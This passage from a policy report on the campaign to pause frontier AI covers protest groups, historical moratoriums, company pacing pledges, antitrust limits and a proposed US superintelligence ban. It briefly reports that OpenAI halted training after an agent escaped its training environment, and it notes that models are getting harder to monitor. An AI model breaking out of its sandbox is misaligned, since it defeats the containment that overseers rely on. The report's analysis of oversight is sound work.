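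In experiments on a subject close to AI, Rabia Kodapanakkal and three colleagues (2022) showed American adults messages against two uses of big data, crime surveillance and algorithms that select job applicants. Some people read moral arguments and others read practical ones, and both kinds were persuasive. The moral arguments made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and left them less willing to compromise, while the practical arguments made people see it less in moral terms. A campaigner could therefore use either kind to gain supporters, but moral arguments are the better choice for gaining supporters who will refuse a weak bill, although those supporters may also refuse a fairly good one.

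Opponents of a halt can also have moral convictions, such as the belief that it would condemn patients to death or let a dictatorship control the future.

### The campaign groups

The groups that want to slow or stop AI agree that companies shouldn't decide the matter alone, and on little else.

| Group | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| **PauseAI** | A pause in frontier training | Legal protest, lobbying |
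| **Stop AI** | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience |
| **Pull The Plug** | Binding citizens' assemblies | Disruption of events, marches |
| **ControlAI** | Binding rules, and a ban on superintelligence | Private briefings for lawmakers |
| **Machine Intelligence Research Institute** | An international ban on superintelligence | Books, interviews, a draft treaty |
| **Team Human** | A global slowdown through treaties | Online videos, a petition |

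PauseAI took its name from the 2023 pause letter. Joep Meindertsma founded it that May in the Dutch city of Utrecht, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, as Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). It has groups in 17 countries, and alarming news brings it volunteers. About 100 people a week volunteered after the attack on Hugging Face, twice the earlier rate, and 681 signed up in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits these figures to The Guardian.

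PauseAI's British branch has little money. Joseph Miller, who suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run it, put the cost of its staff and activities at about £100,000 a year, with funding secured only until the middle of 2026. Its clearest result came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. Attendance at protests has grown more slowly than sign-ups. A few dozen people came to a PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025, and about 300 to a march the following February, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group's march in November 2026, after the warnings that fall, drew hundreds (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

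Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, runs a separate organization called PauseAI US. It has coordinated emails supporting a global treaty and worked with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, to add the risk of extinction to the union's worries about digital copies of its members (*AMA PauseAI US needs money*).

Elmore expelled two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. The group nearly broke up in late 2025. Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI. Stop AI has removed both founders, and its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence.

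ControlAI, a small nonprofit in London, works mostly in private, briefing politicians one at a time and asking them to sign a public statement. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. But they were asking for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which a minister could introduce without halting any training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley spent two decades on theoretical research on making advanced AI safe, then concluded that this work would not be ready in time and turned to persuading the public. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. That December the institute opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

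Religious leaders can reach people who will never read a book about AI, and they already have the authority to call something wrong. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, has endorsements from the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, ControlAI and PauseAI. But an endorsement takes a religious body little effort. A campaign from the pulpit would show much more commitment, and there has not yet been a large one about AI.

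### Team Human

The newest campaign, Team Human, has the largest audience. A group of YouTube creators launched it on October 3, 2026, and asked their viewers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Those who joined include Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos and has 83 million subscribers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialized chips that frontier AI needs, and that the United States, China and other major nations slow down together under a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

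The campaign says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this is a sum of subscriptions. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, so they are counted more than once, and subscribing to a channel is not the same as signing a petition. The creators say that nobody paid them to join, but the Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign and has promised to deliver the signatures to legislators, separately sponsors some videos on AI safety.

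Their reasons for joining vary. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the July attack on Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole mentions the environment and the decline of critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. A slowdown in frontier training would do little about misinformation, which people can already produce with existing models.

### Arguments over tactics

Campaigners disagree about how to treat the people who build AI. Some of PauseAI's supporters care less about legislation than about trying to make the industry so disreputable that it loses recruits, investors and friends, which they think would work faster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who believes AI could destroy humanity's future, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, and Elmore called him a sellout.

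Others want to work with the companies, or at least with their staff. The strongest warnings of 2026 came from insiders, and people who feel despised may stop talking to their critics. Stigma might also drive out the most worried employees first. Supporters of stigma can point to the audience that Coxon gained by leaving, and they can quote Anthropic, which told its investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". But the movement can't fully separate itself from the industry, because an anonymous donor who works in AI backs Pull The Plug and several other campaigns depend on money from technology insiders.

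A second dispute is about whether disruptive protest helps. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organization, considers direct action such as gluing oneself to roads "extremely counterproductive", because it would let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), extreme protests reduced public support for the movements behind them, even among people who sympathized with the cause. Yet radicals can make moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a faction with radical tactics increased support for a moderate faction of the same movement. After the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022, surveys showed a rise in support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

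Elmore seems to have had this arrangement in mind when she said in 2024 that she wanted PauseAI to be "the moderate base" for other organizations, as quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. But it works only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, and that is difficult when two groups are called PauseAI and Stop AI. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but they still had to spend the following days answering questions about him.

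Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the movement critically, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against treating people who want a pause as violent extremists, and thinks that ignoring their concerns would make violence more likely. Both can be right, which is a problem for campaigners. Telling people that a company may kill their children is central to the consent argument, and a few listeners may conclude that this justifies any response. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI sees nonviolent protest as part of the answer, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

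Groups also differ over how much to ask for. A modest demand attracts more people, but it also lets opponents agree without changing much. The heads of the leading AI companies have already said that they favor slowing down in some form. A demand for a full stop is harder to evade, because anyone can see whether training has stopped, but it gives politicians a reason to avoid the group. Team Human demands a slowdown but also says that it joins the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, who want a prohibition. A politician who received its petition could reasonably be unsure which of the two it was asking for.

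The breadth of the coalition creates a similar problem. Transformer describes a split between safety campaigners, who fear for humanity's survival, and ethics campaigners, who worry about harm that AI is already doing. The two groups marched together in London in February, but negotiating together would be harder, since many ethics campaigners would accept better rules for existing products, while many safety campaigners would give up those rules to get a limit on the next generation of models.

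Finally, campaigners fear that AI will become another partisan issue in the United States. A cross-party coalition is possible, since the endorsers of the Pro-Human declaration include both the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, which tends to appeal to conservatives. But Sanders and Casar's bill comes from the left, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, several of their leaders promised to slow the building of AI infrastructure, while Republicans continued to promote faster development, according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*. If the movement sided with one party, that party would at least need its votes. But a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party can expect to hold alone, and moral conviction makes the other party's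 voters harder to win back.

### The nuclear freeze: a majority that won no freeze

American campaigners have built a mass movement to halt an arms race before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to fit on a ballot and required neither country to disarm first. As many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. In May 1983, after a long public debate about the morality of deterrence, America's Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons. National polls generally found that about 70% or more of Americans supported the freeze.

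The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to release money for a new missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the resolution in October. The Democrats nominated a supporter of the freeze, Walter Mondale, for president in 1984, and Ronald Reagan beat him in 49 states. Many people had supported a freeze, but few changed their vote over it, and support fell in polls that raised the possibility of Soviet cheating.

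The movement may nevertheless have changed policy. Reagan came to office hostile to arms control. By April 1982 he was saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and talks on long-range missiles began that June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that public pressure pushed the administration to negotiate sooner than it intended, and the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the movement with much of the disarmament that followed. Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the campaign was already fading. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Public pressure probably explains the early talks better than it explains the treaty.

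Reagan also answered the movement without giving it what it wanted. In March 1983 he proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which offered frightened voters safety through more technology. AI companies can make a similar offer, and to some extent already do, by promising that better AI will protect people from dangerous AI.

In that arms race, only the American side had voters to persuade. When a small group in Moscow began campaigning for peace independently of the Soviet government in 1982, the authorities harassed and arrested its members. American supporters of a joint halt with China would face a similar imbalance.

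### Genetically modified food: a minority with a veto

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won a moratorium that lasted more than five years. In 1996, the British government admitted that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably spread to people, after assuring them for years that beef was safe. Later that year, the first big shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe. GM crops had no scientific connection to BSE, but Europeans were unwilling to trust officials' assurances about another food.

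The campaign targeted two weak points, one of which was the supermarkets. The first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers lost nothing by refusing them. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed within about a year. Competition, which makes restraint so hard in AI, encouraged it here because each chain feared losing customers if it was the last to act.

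The other weak point was the law, because nobody could sell a new GM crop in the European Union without approval. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and on tracing GM ingredients. Together they held 30 of the member governments' 87 votes, enough to deny any crop the majority it needed. The European Commission could have approved crops anyway, but chose not to. The last approval before the moratorium came in October 1998 and the next in May 2004, after the new rules had become law.

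The burden of proof explains much of the difference between these two campaigns. The arms race continued when American politicians did nothing about the freeze, whereas a crop stayed off the European market when governments did nothing about an application, so a minority of governments could block it.

A moratorium can also succeed on bad evidence. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than others. A trade panel ruled in 2006 that the European delays had broken international rules. The moratorium also did not stop the technology. Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops, and European farmers fed them to their animals. Europeans could choose what they ate regardless of what Americans grew, but they would have no similar choice about a disaster caused by an American AI model.

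*Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* compares protests against AI with those against GM food. Small protests attracted a lot of press coverage in both cases, and events such as the BSE scandal moved opinion quickly. The paper identifies a lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protesters. That has changed somewhat, since Sanders and Casar have proposed a pause in Congress, but allies are still far short of a majority.

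### The prospects for a moral campaign in December 2026

A campaign for a full halt in the United States starts from the weaker of these two positions. A company there needs no license to begin a training run, so the campaign must win new legislation, which the company needs only to block. AI also gives ordinary people something they want. Shoppers could refuse GM soy without losing anything, but someone who gives up AI at work may fall behind colleagues who still use it.

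Data centers are the exception, because their builders usually need local permission. Fournes says they give the movement something concrete to protest against, and they also give it something like a European veto. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centers, the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland has gone from 400 listed supporters to 4,000. Local refusals could make frontier training slower and more expensive, but they couldn't stop it, because companies can build in places that welcome them and many objectors would accept a well-sited data center.

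A moral movement strong enough to force a halt is unlikely in the next year or two. The London march drew a few hundred people, far fewer than the 1982 crowd in New York, which still didn't win a nuclear freeze. Campaigners could plausibly make it politically damaging for a government to refuse to negotiate, as the freeze movement may have done. That would take fewer people than forcing a halt, but they must be willing to vote on the issue, and the groups would have to agree on one demand that a politician can either meet or be seen to reject.

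## Why AI companies offer to slow down only together

The heads of several leading AI companies now say they want to slow down, mostly on the condition that their competitors do too. A conditional pledge like this, whether to slow down or to stop, may never require a company to do anything, even though it sounds like a large concession.

### How a conditional pledge works

OpenAI made an early conditional pledge in its 2018 charter. If a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one met these conditions.

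A pledge to slow down only if rivals do commits a company to nothing until somebody decides that the rivals have slowed down enough. If the company decides this itself, it can always find a rival that hasn't. Even if everyone is honest, two companies that each promise to stop once the other has stopped can go on training indefinitely without breaking their promises.

The condition also gets harder to satisfy as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 80% likely to comply. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the company requires only four to comply, the chance rises to about 74%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a pledge that requires only a set number of rivals to join is still more likely to take effect than one that requires all of them.

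The 2023 proposal *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, avoids some of these problems by tying pauses to failed tests. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would study the danger together and resume only once they had met agreed safety standards. The proposal has four versions. In the first and weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second they sign an agreement, in the third they also share a single auditor, and in the fourth the law requires the tests and the pauses. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed something like the second version, and Anthropic something like the fourth.

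### Anthropic's changing position

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, regardless of what its rivals did. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can reasonably argue that pausing might hand the lead to a careless rival, but the change makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

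That June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause but stressed that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4 called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

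Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first of his three steps, letting in embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

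By November 30, when he published the second part of his essay, Amodei wanted a law. He had concluded that voluntary action was not enough, because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public.

### Amodei's five principles

The law would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* details the law's five parts.

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
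2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
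5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but does not say where the thresholds should be.

The fourth principle is the most original. If AI systems became able to design and train their successors almost instantly, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow about 26. This wait will have little effect while people still take months to produce each new model, but Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

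A company could get around even a 90-day wait. Its older models would continue doing research in the meantime, and it could improve its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". The exception for safety work would also be hard to police, because a model that writes better software for monitoring training runs may make those runs more efficient too.

Amodei again ruled out a full stop, but regulators with the powers in his second and fifth principles could order a company to stop a training run.

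### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Companies would raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

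This goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect. They argue that people could lose control even of a system that perfectly shared human values, if it were too far beyond their understanding. A developer that had solved alignment would therefore still face a limit.

However, Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They also give governments no specific role. Companies would have to agree on all this themselves, which The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts they will find difficult. Altman has taken his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed.

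OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

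A shared measure would be useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on November 22, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how models compare with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans, although those models were far less capable than humans at most other things.

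OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor models. It acknowledges that monitoring has become harder as models have improved (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* treats the difficulty of monitoring GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, as alarming. A strict version of the test might therefore require OpenAI to stop now. Its leaders don't seem to intend this, since they also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

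### What the companies have stopped

Both companies stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of the closed environment where it was being trained. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

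Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

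| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
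| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

These decisions show that a company can stop alone for a few weeks despite competition. None of them amounts to a halt, because each company chose what to stop and could resume whenever it liked. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown.

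Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one, so they have to take Anthropic's word that it had intended to start in November. An evaluator inside the company could check its plans and computer records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, an awkward finding for a company that says it wants to slow down.

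Yet Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores, although competitors could learn from them. But outsiders can't verify the scores, because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real disadvantage against them. This is a good argument for having trusted outside evaluators at every company. They could tell each company whether the others had really slowed down, without revealing the others' secrets.

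### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, possibly including an agreement to train fewer or weaker models. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) identifies three areas of concern for AI companies: restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. A joint halt in training would be most at risk of being treated as a restriction on output.

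Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies would be delaying a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but a court might not consider that difference decisive.

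Even a public offer to slow down carries some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that he would end a price war if his rival cooperated. Valassis settled. A listed AI company that announces its terms for slowing down is doing something similar, although its stated purpose is safety rather than higher prices.

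Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement to slow down, but any company may decide alone to delay a model. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have also generally been free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a company that neither slows down nor supports a law that would make every company do so.

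In his September essay, Amodei suggested that governments could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that Congress model an antitrust exemption on the one for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Even without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* also calls for the two agencies to clarify their position. But guidance about research might not cover an agreement to stop training.

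### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord does not work as an antitrust waiver for a joint slowdown. Its measures hardly need one, because a company can appoint an auditor without agreeing with its competitors to limit anything. A president also cannot exempt companies from a statute by approving of what they do. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise gasoline prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

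The accord might still offer some practical protection. The Justice Department is unlikely to sue companies for cooperation that the president has publicly praised. But a later administration might sue, and so could state attorneys general and customers. Customers who won could collect three times their losses. A company's lawyers would have good reason to want an act of Congress before the company agreed to a joint limit on training.

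### Self-interest and the stock listing

Critics accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generics could reach the market. It objects particularly to letting the government block models, which could keep freely downloadable ones from competing with Anthropic's. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes a similar complaint about "regulatory monopolies" from China's Global Times.

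Several details of Amodei's November plan count against this charge. He would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single lenient federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a system of federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on. Congress could easily enact preemption, which would help the company, and leave the rest for later.

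A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still make the public safer, so it matters which competitors the rule would hold back. A limit above today's best models would restrain the leaders and let everyone else catch up, so a leader would have little competitive reason to want one. Expensive tests and audits would instead be hardest on a company that has just reached the frontier and has less money to pay for them.

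Other critics see the talk of pacing as marketing. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had already confidentially filed for a stock listing, and warnings that a product is extraordinarily powerful could attract investors as well as frighten them. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model might not be the best sales pitch.

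The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove much. Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he announced the delay in pretraining after the listing, when it could no longer affect the price at which the company sold its shares. But the delay doesn't seem to have cost shareholders much. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, and Anthropic may have been able to use the chips set aside for training to serve paying customers. The six-week delay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a long one that let a rival overtake the company would have been.

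### Whether company support brings a halt nearer

The companies' support makes it easier to pass a law on testing, evaluators and thresholds, because legislators can say that the industry's leaders asked for one. A halt would need many of the same tests, evaluators and thresholds. Regulators with the powers that Amodei proposes could also end up imposing a halt. If no developer could meet their safety standard, frontier training would stop until one could. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. Taken literally, this puts the burden of proof on developers, but a company judging its own case would probably find it convincing.

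The companies are offering to slow down together, not to stop. If everyone joined, Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but he would still have other reasons to oppose a halt: AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, better verification could persuade Amodei to accept stricter pacing but not a halt.

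Company support could also weaken the demand for a halt by giving politicians a respectable alternative. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban by three to one, and a pacing law could satisfy many of them. Amodei's second essay asked for a law that would be easier to pass than the ban on superintelligence Greg Casar wants, though Casar replied to it, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

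So in the next year or two, the companies are more likely to substitute pacing for a halt than to bring a halt closer. The outcome would depend on the details of any pacing law, especially whether regulators could block training as well as release, and whether a developer would have to wait if it could not show that its next model was safe.

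## How national politics advances or blocks a halt

Only a government can stop a company that refuses to slow down. In the United States, that would normally take an act of Congress, and opponents can block a bill at several stages. AI must reach the agenda, a party must take a position, a committee must approve a bill, both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto.

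### From majority opinion to law

Governments follow public opinion only loosely. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared answers to 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 with what the federal government later did. When 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no influence. Other researchers dispute this second finding, partly because affluent and average Americans usually want the same things. Few dispute, however, that the American system favors the status quo, which for AI means continued training.

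Voters have more influence on issues they pay attention to. Pepper Culpepper, who studied disputes over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, argued in 2011 that businesses usually win on issues the public ignores and lose some of that advantage once an issue becomes prominent. AI had become prominent by the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

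That poll combined two issues, and many voters may have been thinking only of data centers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centers were on the ballot and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which a halt to frontier training would address only indirectly.

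AI is on the agenda in Congress, but bills have stalled between committee and the floor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a 269-page AI package in June. They split it up because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the most powerful models were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing.

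### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Among the main proposals in Congress, only Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a halt. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, with Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original sponsors.

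The bill would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the pause would cover models as large as the best of early 2023. The Standard explains that the bill would also stop companies from deploying covered systems they had not yet released. Companies could not modify covered systems either, so they might be unable to retrain a model to fix a safety fault.

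A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists, would write the rules for ending the pause. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout their development and use, and could order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

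The pause could not end until the department was fully staffed, so its length would depend on the politicians who appointed the staff. The Senate did not confirm a director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until 2013, three years after Congress created the agency, because Republican senators objected to its powers. Opponents of AI could delay appointments in the same way to prolong the pause. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly with people who would write weak rules.

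The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution, and could also lose the assets and intellectual property involved.

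The new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The American pause would begin whether or not those agreements were in place, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this.

### Whether regulators could apply the definition

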